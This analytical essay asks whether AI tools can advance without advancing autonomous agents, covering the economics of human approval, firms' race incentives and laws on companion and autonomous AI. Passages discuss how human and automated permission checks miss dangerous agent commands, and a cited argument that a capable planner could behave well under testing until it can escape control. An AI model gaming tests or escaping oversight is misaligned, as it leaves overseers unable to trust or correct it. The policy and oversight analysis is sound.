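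Barak doesn't deny that people will build agents this way. He argues that many agents can share the same predictor, which makes a world of many competing agents more likely than one dominated by a single agent, though he doesn't claim it would be safer. One critic replied that a predictor can very easily be turned into an agent and that competition will push developers to do so. Barak agreed that they can, but argued that predicting fixed data would remain the most efficient way to turn computation into intelligence, because no system could take trillions of training steps if it had to act and wait for a reward each time.

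The estimate still fits conversions that take little computation, like the one by Shen and colleagues, but it no longer fits all of them. Nvidia put the smaller of the two models through up to 500 billion tokens of mid-training and another 100 billion of fine-tuning aimed mainly at agents' tasks, which is far too much to call a light adapter. A small share of the computation can also make a large difference to what a system does.

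If agency is a thin layer on top of an underlying model, a rule aimed at that layer could leave useful predictors alone, but the layer is so cheap to add that a regulator would have to watch every team with $2,000. The underlying model is much easier to watch, but limits on it would also hold back tools. The best target may be the expensive part of agent training, such as large collections of practice tasks and long runs of reinforcement learning. Few organisations can afford these, and they contribute most to the long-running agents that the policy is meant to slow.

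### What would loosen the coupling

Narrower training data are an obvious possibility. *talkie-1930-coder*, by a developer who publishes as ricdomolm, amounts to an extreme test. It started with a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on English text from before 1931, which included no computer code. According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the model's makers also trained a second model on modern data, with the same architecture and amount of computation. After training to imitate 100,000 agent trajectories, the model built on old text solved 4.48% of coding problems and the modern one 5.75%. Leaving out almost a century of text made surprisingly little difference, though both scores are so low that stronger models might show a larger gap. *Introducing talkie* also reports that models trained on such old text can solve some Python problems when their prompt contains examples.

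Removing a subject from a general model's training data may give little protection, because later training can put it back. A model that lacks general ability is harder to turn into an agent. *ZGCM-1* (2026) found that training a model only on agents' tasks made it worse at using its tools, and concluded that skill as an agent depends on broad abilities. AlphaFold lacks those abilities, so nobody can make it run a laboratory, although an agent that runs one can still use it to predict protein structures.

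A system's design can also make it a poor agent. Bengio's Predictor would return probabilities and never learn to use tools. A scaffold could still make an agent from it by getting 20 possible actions from another source, querying the Predictor for each one's chance of success, and carrying out the most likely to succeed. A 500-step job would then take 10,000 queries. This makes agents slower and more expensive, which may deter a business but not a determined attacker.

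Regulators would need a way to test whether a design resists conversion. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) describes one test, in which an untrained model is shown the record of a successful agent's work up to the decisive step and is checked for whether it can recognise or produce that step. Singhal and colleagues found that similar measures didn't predict results after training reliably enough to guide their decisions. It would be safer to train the model as an agent and see how it performs, which is affordable at the prices in the table.

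Keeping a model's weights closed stops outsiders from training it, but they can still build a scaffold around it or copy its behaviour. An earlier project, SWE-smith, paid about $0.52 per trajectory for runs by Claude 3.7, a closed model, and used them to train open models. Shen and colleagues consider a model's full reasoning essential for good training data, and note that companies often hide it. Hiding it therefore weakens the link between progress in tools and progress in agents, but also makes the reasoning harder for users to check.

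Tools that strengthen defence and oversight may be worth advancing even if they also help agents. The two effects are hard to separate in automatic checks on software. Zhang and colleagues used AI models to audit a popular set of practice tasks and found that 55% of the tasks they judged had a test that rejected correct solutions. Agents trained by reinforcement learning on audited tasks then scored 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points higher on two benchmarks than agents trained on the original tasks. The same kind of audit could help a company find faulty tests in its own software. Shen and colleagues saw no benefit from checking the runs their model was trained to imitate, so better checks probably help reinforcement learning more than imitation.

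### Sorting research by how much it feeds agents

| Kind of research | Effect on agents | Main reason | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent training, practice tasks and scaffolds | Direct | This is work on agents, even if a company sells the result as a tool | High |
| More capable general language models | Strong | The same training turns a better model into a better agent | High |
| Automatic checks for software and proofs | Strong | They supply rewards for reinforcement learning | Moderate, since the measurements come from software |
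| Brain emulation | Strong, by way of neuromorphic AI | Partial results are useful before emulation works | Low, since nobody has tested the prediction |
| Predictors without goals | Moderate | They can score an agent's plans but don't act | Low, since no finished system exists |
| Research on models' inner workings | Moderate, with benefits for oversight | It can make both tools and agents more reliable | Low |
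| Narrow scientific models | Weak | Agents can use them, but nobody can turn them into general agents | Fairly high |

Premise 4 is close to false for general language models, which are what most people mean by AI tools. It is much more plausible for narrow scientific models, so a funder who wanted to advance tools without advancing agents would start with those. But some narrow models can design toxic molecules, and a collection of narrow models can't replace a general assistant that many people already use every day.

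## Economic pressure toward agents

A foundation can pay for narrow scientific models on its own, but slowing the development of agents requires restraint from companies that make money by selling them. Premise 5 is that firms and states can be held to the policy even when it goes against their incentives. How hard that would be depends largely on how much more an agent is worth than a tool.

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, argues that agents are worth much more than tools for two reasons. First, agents are faster and cheaper because nobody has to approve each step they take. Second, they become more intelligent than tools because they can choose their own data, computation and experiments. A law that required human approval would remove much of the commercial advantage of selling agents, but if Gwern's second claim is right, laboratories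 would still have a reason to train them.

### What human approval costs

The economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process can speed up when only part of it gets faster. If people account for a share h of the total time, then even infinitely fast software can speed up the whole process by a factor of at most 1/h. Gwern's example is a trading program whose human overseer causes half the delay. Improving the program can never make trading more than twice as fast.

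As software gets faster, human review takes up a larger share of the total time. Suppose a clinic's model takes nine minutes to draft a treatment plan and a doctor takes one minute to approve it. Removing the doctor saves 10% of the time. If the model becomes ten times faster, the whole process takes 1.9 minutes, and removing the doctor saves more than half of that.

Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI job falls by at least a factor of four each year. At that rate, a job that now costs $1 in computing and 50 cents in human review would, in two years, cost about 6 cents in computing and still 50 cents in review, making review most of the cost. Genewein and colleagues expect the tasks that still need people to become bottlenecks, which raises the pressure to automate those tasks too.

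A person can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", human players work with chess programs. For years they contributed a lot by choosing among the moves their programs suggested. But according to Gwern, from around 2007 human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

Review pays for itself when it prevents losses greater than its cost. Suppose, for example, that an agent proposes 1,000 actions, and a reviewer who costs $60 an hour spends 30 seconds on each. Reviewing all of them takes 8.3 hours and costs $500. Reviewing only the riskiest 5% takes 25 minutes and costs $25.

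Each check costs 50 cents. If 1% of the actions are wrong and the reviewer catches half of the errors, a check prevents an error 0.5% of the time. Review then pays only where an average error costs more than

$0.50 / (0.01 × 0.5) = $100.

Human review is much more cost-effective when a business reviews only the riskiest actions. If half of the ten errors fall among the riskiest 50 actions, 10% of those actions are wrong, and reviewing them saves money if an error costs more than $10. A business would therefore probably keep human review for only a small share of actions.

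The calculation leaves out the time an agent spends waiting. A 30-second approval can delay a job by an hour if the reviewer is at lunch. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that when its coding agent asks for frequent approvals, "you can't kick off a large task and walk away".

More importantly, it leaves out rare catastrophes whose costs fall on other people. Suppose one action in 100 million causes $1 billion of damage to outsiders. The expected damage is $10 per action, so a 50-cent check that catches half of these disasters is worth $5 to society. But a firm with only $20 million to lose would go bankrupt before paying for the rest of the damage. Its own expected loss is 20 cents per action, so the check is worth only 10 cents to the firm, and both it and its competitors would skip it.

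### Whether agency makes a system more intelligent

Gwern's second claim starts from the argument that an agent can do everything a tool can, because it can always choose only to answer. It can also do better when acting helps. The best agent should therefore be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting is useless.

The argument that AI systems often benefit from being able to act comes from research on learning. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the temperature at which a protein breaks down, to within a thousandth of the possible range. It will need about 1,000 tests if it picks temperatures at random, but only ten if it always tests the middle of the remaining range. The best next test depends on the results so far, so a system that chooses its own experiments can learn far more from each one.

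For some problems, a fixed collection of data is nearly useless. Gwern gives the example of a robot arm learning to grip. A record of random arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a system trained only on that record would have nothing to imitate. A system that acts on its best guess, measures the result and tries again can make progress. Similarly, AlphaGo reached a professional level by predicting human moves, and became superhuman by playing against itself.

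Gwern also argues that a tool AI can be unsafe because of gaps in its training data. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so records of their work rarely show what happens after such a mistake. A model trained on those records may fail badly as soon as it meets an unusual case. Practicing the task would expose these gaps quickly.

As of 2026, there is good evidence that AI improves with practice, such as the gains from reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Many models now also decide how long to think about a problem, and Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that AI is already using such reasoning to produce better training data for later models. But language models first learned most of what they know from text, without acting, and Gwern concedes that reinforcement learning is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch.

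Gwern also uses "action" very broadly, to include attention, the mechanism by which a network gives more weight to some parts of its input than others. A translation system that gives more weight to a verb than to a comma is making a choice in this sense, but it isn't choosing actions for their effects on the world. Many of the essay's examples therefore show that flexible computation helps, which supporters of tool AI can accept.

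Developers can also let an AI act only during training and then release a fixed version that only gives advice, as Drexler's model allows. Gwern's second claim is therefore fairly convincing about how developers will train AI but less convincing about what they must sell. So a ban on selling agents would leave some of the pressure to build them, especially in research, where much of the work is choosing the next experiment.

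### How much autonomy users give

The best public data on how people supervise agents come from one company, Anthropic. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the coding agent Claude Code and with software that customers build on Anthropic's models through its API. New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

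Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops.) Anthropic takes this as a sign that these users were still supervising, but had switched from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary.

Most unattended work was short, with a median turn of about 45 seconds. The longest turns, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The growth was steady across model releases, so Anthropic concludes that models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them. If so, autonomy could keep increasing for a while even if developers stopped improving their models.

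The study also examined nearly a million API tool calls, in which a model uses other software. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was 87% for the simplest tasks but 67% for complex ones. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic often couldn't see what happened afterward. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can undo most mistakes, so the figures may be a poor guide to hospitals or banks.

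The study describes the product when it still required user approval by default. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default for most individual and team plans, so that a second AI model checks each action, blocks those it classifies as dangerous and lets the rest proceed. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) justifies the change by reporting that users approved 97% of requests and that a quarter of interactive sessions already began with permission checks switched off.

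A high approval rate could just mean that most requests are harmless, so Anthropic ran an experiment. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Once in each session, the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers also became less attentive, catching about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

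The earlier example assumed that a reviewer catches half of errors, which looks generous given these numbers. If the reviewer catches only 13.6%, checking every action pays only where an error costs more than about $370. Adding a person after the automated check is even harder to justify. The automated check allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those, so adding a person would have stopped about 0.57% of the total. At that rate, and with 1% of actions dangerous, a 50-cent human check pays only where an error costs about $8,800 or more.

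The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than people whose own work was at risk. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in longer, uninterrupted runs. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) agrees that automated checks are better than constant requests for approval, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

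People may be more useful reviewing plans than individual actions. According to the same announcement, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work, compared with 3% of its requests to take individual actions. A plan gives users something to disagree with, whereas repeated requests to run commands mostly get in the way. Some companies also review the finished work. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, agents work overnight and engineers review their changes in the morning. Requiring people to approve plans and results would therefore be much less burdensome than requiring them to approve every step, and would probably protect them better, but it would also allow agents a good deal of autonomy in between.

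There is less evidence on how much the extra autonomy is worth. Anthropic reports that teams and businesses using automated checks submit about 25% more code changes. But these users chose the feature, so they may have been more productive already, and more changes don't always mean better software.

Revenue from agents is hard to separate from revenue from chat because one subscription often covers both. When Anthropic announced a funding round in February 2026, it put Claude Code's annualised revenue at over $2.5 billion, nearly a fifth of the company's total of about $14 billion. That figure doesn't include the agents that customers build through the API. Agents were a large business by then, though chat and other uses may still have brought in more.

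People still use AI for assistance as well as automation. The Anthropic Economic Index reports classify conversations as assistance when people work through a task with Claude, and as automation when they hand the task over. In the January 2026 report, 52% of conversations in the chat app counted as assistance and 45% as automation. Business use through the API was far more automated, at 77% in the September 2025 report. Automation includes one-step requests such as translating a letter, which require hardly any agency, so the automation shares overstate how much people rely on agents.

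### Why replacing workers pays more than assisting them

Agents save the cost of approvals, and the companies that sell them can also try to collect some of the wages of the people the agents replace. Anthony Aguirre argues in *Keep The Future Human* that these wages are the larger incentive and explain much of the investment in AGI. For example, if a worker costs $60,000 a year and a tool makes that worker 20% more productive, an employer should pay at most about $12,000 a year for the tool. An agent that does the whole job could be worth up to $60,000 a year.

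In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that businesses, researchers and governments all have too much incentive to imitate people and too little to assist them. The title refers to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person. Taxes are part of the problem. If two companies each make $1 billion in profit, one with a thousand employees and one with none, the first also generates payroll and income taxes that the second avoids, even though society may prefer the first. Researchers add to the problem by treating human performance as the standard to match.

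Workers who are easy to replace lose bargaining power and, with it, some of their political influence. The machines' owners then have little reason to change course, which is why Brynjolfsson calls this situation a trap.

Brynjolfsson also thinks that assistance creates more value than replacement in the long run. He imagines an inventor automating every job in ancient Greece. Pots and tunics would have been almost free, but nobody would have had antibiotics or aeroplanes, because most of the rise in living standards since then has come from doing things nobody could do before. If this is right, the market's preference for replacement doesn't show that replacement is better for society, and changing taxes could shift some investment toward assistance without a ban on agents.

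Brynjolfsson's argument is about "human-like" AI, which matches people's abilities closely enough to do their jobs but need not be very agentic. A translation program, for example, can replace translators without having much agency, persistence or self-modelling. The pressure to replace workers becomes pressure to build agents mainly in jobs that involve many connected decisions, such as managing a project or running a clinic.

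It is also uncertain how much developers would earn from agents. If five developers sell agents that can do the same $60,000 job, competition may push the price down towards the cost of computing, leaving most of the savings to employers and their customers. Employers would still want agents, but developers would have less reason to spend heavily on building them.

### Forces that favour tools

Gwern accepts that regulation, unusual situations and fear of very large losses can slow the adoption of agents. A company that must pay for its agent's mistakes has a reason to keep people involved, though the strength of that reason depends on liability law. Failures that affect many copies at once are especially worrying for a business, because one flaw could let an attacker into every system that uses the same agent. The 2026 break-ins gave customers a concrete reason to fear this.

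Many customers want control over AI systems. When Anthropic made automated checks the default for smaller customers in August, it left them off for large organisations at first, to give administrators time to review the change. Administrators can also switch the checks off, and users can add rules against particular actions. These customers were still buying an agent, and in this case the demand for control led to better permissions and more settings. This suggests that such demand may do more to make agents manageable than to increase sales of tools.

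Microsoft has made the most explicit commitment to control. In Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Mustafa Suleyman says the company aims to build advanced systems that tend to be domain-specific, rather than an unlimited entity "with high degrees of autonomy". Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) lists advanced autonomy and loss of control among the risks the company assesses its most advanced models for.

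In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for the models it develops itself. Gibson's *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (2026) reports that the code puts predictable safety and control ahead of all-purpose superintelligence or unchecked autonomy. Models must stay within the bounds their operators set and must not expand their own goals. They and any AI systems they delegate work to must accept correction and shutdown. Users and operators can't override the code's red lines, which include a ban on assisting cyberattacks. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) adds that models must treat any violation of the code as a failure, so a model that finished its task by breaking into another company's computer would have failed.

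This shows that a large company sees some commercial or political value in promising control. It is weaker evidence that the market favours tools. The rule about delegation only makes sense for systems that act with some independence, and the web page for Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* also advertises a coding model as "agentic". The code mostly restricts how agents behave. Hennis (2026) points out in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* that it also doesn't bind other companies' models that Microsoft hosts. A customer who wants more autonomy may therefore be able to get it without leaving Microsoft. The company plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027, and it is too early to know whether the code will reduce its sales.

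### Why firms race even when they would prefer not to

Companies might keep building agents even if they all thought stopping would be better. In the table, two firms each decide whether to sell tools or agents. The figures are invented annual profits in billions of dollars, with Firm A's first.

| | Firm B sells tools | Firm B sells agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A sells tools** | 5, 5 | 1, 7 |
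| **Firm A sells agents** | 7, 1 | 2, 2 |

If both firms sell tools, they split a $10 billion market. Agents expand the market to $12 billion. If only one firm sells agents, it takes $9 billion, and if both do, they get $6 billion each. But every firm that sells agents costs each of the two firms an expected $2 billion, for instance through accidents that damage trust in the industry. The table's figures include these losses but not harm to everyone else.

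If Firm B sells tools, Firm A earns 7 by selling agents and 5 by selling tools. If Firm B sells agents, Firm A earns 2 by selling agents and 1 by selling tools. Firm A earns more by selling agents either way, and the same reasoning applies to Firm B. Both therefore sell agents and earn 2 each, although they would each earn 5 if both sold tools. This is a collective-action problem, in which each party's best choice leaves them all worse off.

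The problem depends on how dangerous the firms think agents are. If the expected loss were $5 billion instead of $2 billion, a firm that sold agents alone would earn only $4 billion, so neither firm would want to sell them. But suppose Firm A believes the loss is $5 billion and Firm B believes it is $2 billion. Firm B will sell agents, and Firm A will suffer the losses even though it sells only tools. The most optimistic developer can therefore determine how much risk everyone faces, even if its estimate is wrong.

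Firms also compete year after year, which gives them some chance to cooperate. If Firm A breaks an agreement to sell only tools, it gains $2 billion in the first year. If Firm B then responds by selling agents too, Firm A earns $3 billion less in every later year than if it had kept the agreement. A patient firm would therefore keep the agreement, provided its rival could quickly detect cheating. Quick detection is realistic for products on public sale, but much less so for agents that a company uses only in its own research.

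Leading developers have started to talk about the problem in these terms. After the Hugging Face attack, Suleyman said in a Reuters interview carried by BNN Bloomberg that it was time for the laboratories to coordinate. Days earlier, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, had renewed calls for the industry to pace AI development. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) also lists Elon Musk among those calling for a slowdown. These statements fit the table, in which each firm would like everyone to hold back but loses money if it holds back alone. However, a company that privately intended to keep racing could say the same thing.

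An outside penalty could solve the problem in the table. If selling agents cost a firm an extra $2.1 billion a year, each firm would earn more from tools whatever the other did. A government could impose such a penalty on firms it can regulate, but rival states face a similar choice about whether to let their own companies build agents.

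## Legal rules keyed to autonomy or humanlikeness

A penalty on selling agents works only if the law can define an agent. By late 2026, governments had written rules for AI that behaves like a companion and guidelines for AI that acts on its own. Researchers had proposed stricter rules for systems that plan far ahead, or that combine autonomy with broad and expert ability. Each of these has a different trigger, which largely determines which systems it slows.

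### Rules on humanlike manner

China adopted its Interim Measures on anthropomorphic AI interaction services on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. The Measures cover only AI services offered to the public in China that simulate a person's personality, ways of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction, such as care or companionship. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research are exempt unless they involve continuing emotional interaction.

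The emotional condition makes "ways of thinking" nearly irrelevant for most agents, even though the phrase sounds like a reference to cognition. An agent that only did chemistry would be exempt even if it reasoned exactly like an experienced chemist and remembered ten years of experiments, while a small model with a script about missing the user would be covered.

Most of the duties concern the user's state of mind. Providers must tell users that they are talking to AI, remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and let them leave when they ask. Providers may not aim to replace users' social lives or make users dependent. They may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative, and children under 14 need a parent's consent for any other humanlike service. If a user seems suicidal, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Providers must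 also file a safety assessment before launch, and again when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly ones. Fines are small for a large company, with a maximum of 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when someone's life or health is harmed, but regulators can also order a company to stop the service.

None of these rules limits how well a system may plan, how much it may remember or what it may represent about itself. Users can delete their chat histories, which gives them some control over stored memory but doesn't stop a company from building memory into its systems. The full text also commits the state to supporting research on the technology and encourages companies to use it for child care and for keeping older people company (Cyberspace Administration of China, 2026, available in Japanese translation as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*). 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), lawyers at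 the Chinese firm Han Kun, explain in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* that regulators used to concentrate on algorithms' performance and content, and now also address how humanlike AI affects people's psychology, behaviour and relationships.

According to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*, China's two largest AI apps, Doubao and Qwen, responded to the rules by shutting down the custom characters that users had built, while keeping their general assistants. This changed how the apps could speak to users, but not the underlying models. Together the apps had roughly 500 million monthly users in March, a figure that double-counts people who used both.

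The boundary is still unclear, because a writing assistant can gradually become a confidant without its developer changing anything. The legal paper *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) therefore recommends defining the core terms with a general description and a list of examples.

New York's law protects only minors but covers many more products. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The bill, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (New York State Senate, 2026), applies to any generative AI system that people can talk to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". Nearly every chatbot fits that description. The law bars operators from providing 12 listed unsafe features to minors or to anyone whose age they haven't checked.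 Each violation can cost up to $25,000.

Most of the features are kinds of output. A chatbot may not suggest that it is human, is alive or has emotions. It may not imply a personal or professional relationship with the user, offer personal opinions, flatter, or ask unprompted questions about feelings. It also may not encourage self-harm or secrecy.

One feature does affect persistence. A chatbot may not use information about a minor's health or personal matters that it learned more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. If a 15-year-old mentions panic attacks on Monday, the chatbot can't bring them up on Wednesday. An operator could comply by filtering what the system retrieves from its notes. An agent that spends weeks on a software project could still keep all its memory of the code. The rule restricts only this use of stored memory, not continuing aims or continued learning.

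Another provision bars operators from deceiving minors about a chatbot's "mechanical and non-sentient nature". The wording treats as settled a question that philosophers and scientists still dispute. If a chatbot told a teenager that nobody knows for certain whether it has experiences, its operator might be breaking the law, even if that were the most accurate answer. Like Mustafa Suleyman's advice that AI should not claim feelings, the provision would hide any feelings a system had.

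The law favours tool AI by exempting systems that only provide research help, technical help or efficiency improvements and can't respond on other topics. A program that only explains algebra would probably qualify, but a general assistant that also does so would not. Business groups consider this too strict. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* quotes the Business Council of New York State as saying that the bill would effectively ban minors from "increasingly essential" tools. *New York bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a technology group's similar warning about tutoring. "Ban" seems too strong, because a general assistant can stay available to minors without the listed features. But the objection has some merit for tutors, since it is hard to teach someone without implying a professional relationship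 or a role of authority.

### Laws that deny AI legal personhood

Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws between 2022 and 2024 that deny legal personhood to AI, animals and parts of the natural environment. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also declare AI systems non-sentient and prevent them from marrying, owning property or serving as company directors.

Such laws would slow anything that requires an AI to hold rights in its own name. An AI could not own the servers it runs on or sue to prevent its deletion. Its owner could not escape a lawsuit by arguing that the software was a separate person and should pay. These limits address some of Hoel and Aguirre's worries about voting and lawsuits, but they may not prevent software from running companies. The company would be the legal person, and the law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that US company law may already let software control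 a company with no human members. A state that wanted to prevent this would have to change its company law, as the Ohio bill would do for directors.

Laws that deny AI systems personhood would barely slow the development of agents. An autonomous clinic, for example, could order drugs in a hospital's name and pay from the hospital's account, so it would not need rights of its own. These laws could make agents slightly more attractive to customers, who would know they could switch one off without a court hearing. And if some AI systems could suffer, denying them personhood would not prevent it.

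### Rules on autonomy

On 8 May 2026 three Chinese agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, the Implementation Opinions. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that the guidelines define an agent as a system capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution. This definition covers agency and at least some persistence, but not whether the system seems human.

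The most useful idea in the guidelines is to classify decisions by who may make them. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, regulators and developers should distinguish decisions that only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions that the agent may make alone. In a clinic, a doctor might have to decide on surgery personally, but could authorise the system to renew certain prescriptions and let it book appointments freely. Users keep the final say and the right to know what the agent does. Classifying decisions avoids having to decide whether the whole system is an agent. But how well it works depends on how carefully people give authorisation, and a user could approve every prescription for a year with one click.

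Further rules depend on where an agent is used. In sensitive sectors, regulators will decide what agents may be used for, and can require filing, testing and recalls. For office work and entertainment, the guidelines rely mostly on self-assessment and rules set by platforms and industry bodies.

The Chinese government is also trying to speed up the development and use of agents. The guidelines call for more research on task planning, long-term memory and cooperation between agents, all capabilities that supporters of slowing humanlike AI would want to hold back. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions* (2026), an official warns that agents' high autonomy and extensive permissions have brought risks such as unauthorised actions and loss of control, but also repeats the government's target of over 70% adoption of agents and similar applications by 2027.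 Geopolitechs describes the approach as deploying first and governing along the way, and adds that many Chinese experts think limits on computing, credit and access will keep agents under control.

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, treats autonomy as a matter of degree. It defines an AI system partly by its "varying levels of autonomy", which covers almost all AI. Stricter duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training compute exceeds a set threshold, but the European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, including its level of autonomy and the tools it can use. The Act sets no level of autonomy at which a model automatically qualifies.

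Developers of these models must test them, reduce their systemic risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, lists loss of control among the risks they should assess. For high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, the Act also requires human oversight suited to the system's autonomy. Greater autonomy can therefore lead to more testing and supervision, but the Act does not ban any level of autonomy in itself. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) criticises the Act for not treating AGI or superintelligence as an unacceptable risk. He adds that it restricts only their use in the EU, not their development, and exempts military AI.

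In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argue that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. A long-term planning agent is a system that prefers one plan to another because it expects the first to serve some goal better over a long period.

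They want a ban rather than a testing requirement because they doubt that tests would reveal the danger. A sufficiently capable planner might recognise a test and behave well until it had a real opportunity to escape control. Giving it a real opportunity during the test would make the test itself dangerous. This argument is strong for systems that plan much better than people, but it applies less to the agents of 2026, which have misbehaved openly during testing. Lawmakers would therefore have to define "sufficiently capable" before anyone had built such a system.

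They would also have to define "long-term". In standard reinforcement learning, a reward t steps in the future counts for γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

of its full value, so training effectively ignores it. With γ = 0.9999 it still counts for about 90%. An inspector could read γ directly from the training code, which makes this one of the more measurable definitions of a lasting aim.

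It still has two gaps. First, a step might last a tenth of a second for a robot but a day for an investment fund. Second, a developer who may train only on one-hour tasks could use a scaffold to link hundreds of them, with notes passed from one to the next. Whether the result counts as a long-term planning agent depends on whether the law applies to the model alone or to the model and its scaffold together.

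### Aguirre's tiers and liability

Aguirre would regulate the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. Strong generality means a system handles a wide range of tasks it wasn't specifically trained for and can learn new ones. Strong intelligence means it matches human experts at the tasks it does best and, if it is general, across a broad range of tasks. A system with more of the three properties would fall into a higher tier, and its developer would have to meet more requirements. A safety case is a documented argument that a system's risk stays below a set level.

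| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | None of the three is strong | Nothing | Nothing | A spam filter |
| RT-1 | One is strong | Nothing | Depends on risk and use, possibly a safety case | AlphaFold, GPT-4 |
| RT-2 | Two are strong | Register with the national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits | MuZero, a program that taught itself several games |
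| RT-3 | All three are strong | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing limited risk, controllability and a kill switch nobody can remove | An expert general agent |
| RT-4 | Training or running it exceeds a compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | None named |

The spam filter and the general agent are added examples, while the others follow from how Aguirre classifies those systems. Tiers based only on these properties would group a harmless image classifier with a virology model, so he suggests moving especially risky systems to a higher tier, even if they are narrow and passive.

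Because regulation takes years, Aguirre would start with liability. Under ordinary US rules, a person injured by a product often has to prove that somebody was at fault. For systems with all three properties, Aguirre would impose strict liability, which makes developers and operators pay for harm even if they were careful. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could recover the full amount from any responsible company, and the companies would divide the cost among themselves. Executives and directors could be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

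Suppose that each year an agent earns its developer $5 million more than a tool would and causes $10 million of harm to outsiders. If victims can prove fault for only a fifth of the harm, the developer pays $2 million and keeps selling the agent. Under strict liability it pays all $10 million, so it would do better to sell the tool. Strict liability therefore works like the penalty in the example of the two competing firms, but nobody has to calculate it in advance. It works less well for disasters that cost more than the developer owns, which is one reason for adding personal liability.

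One safe harbour would return a developer to ordinary liability if it showed an approved agency or auditor that its system is weak, narrow, passive or guaranteed to be safe. Another would cover models trained and run below a compute threshold at least ten times lower than the caps. If that threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP, the 32-billion-parameter model that Shen and colleagues converted could qualify even as an agent, since training it probably took less than a tenth of that compute.

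### "Easily" and "modest"

The scheme depends on whether a regulator can tell a passive system from an autonomous one. Aguirre counts a system as strongly autonomous if it performs, or "can easily be made to perform", many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight. A system counts as passive only if it has very little ability to do such things "even under modest modification". Without the two quoted phrases, a developer could ship an agent with its tools switched off and call it a chat model.

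A leading chat model sold without tools in 2026 is general and matches experts in many fields, so it is at least in RT-2. A strict reading of the autonomy test puts it in RT-3, because a programmer can write a basic scaffold in an afternoon and many chat models can already use tools. Even where a model needs further training, that training can be inexpensive. Shen and colleagues nearly doubled one model's score on coding problems for about $3,000. The chat model's developer would therefore need official approval before training it, and would face strict liability for harm caused by someone else's agent that uses it.

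The same is true of almost every capable general model. A company would then gain no legal advantage by selling the model without tools, so it might as well sell the agent. The incentive to choose the safer product would remain only for narrow and weak systems.

A defender could reasonably reply that the law should treat a chat model as an agent if it can be turned into one in an afternoon. Under RT-3, a developer with a good enough safety case could still release its model. But a rule that applies to nearly every capable general model slows general capability, which the policy was supposed to leave alone.

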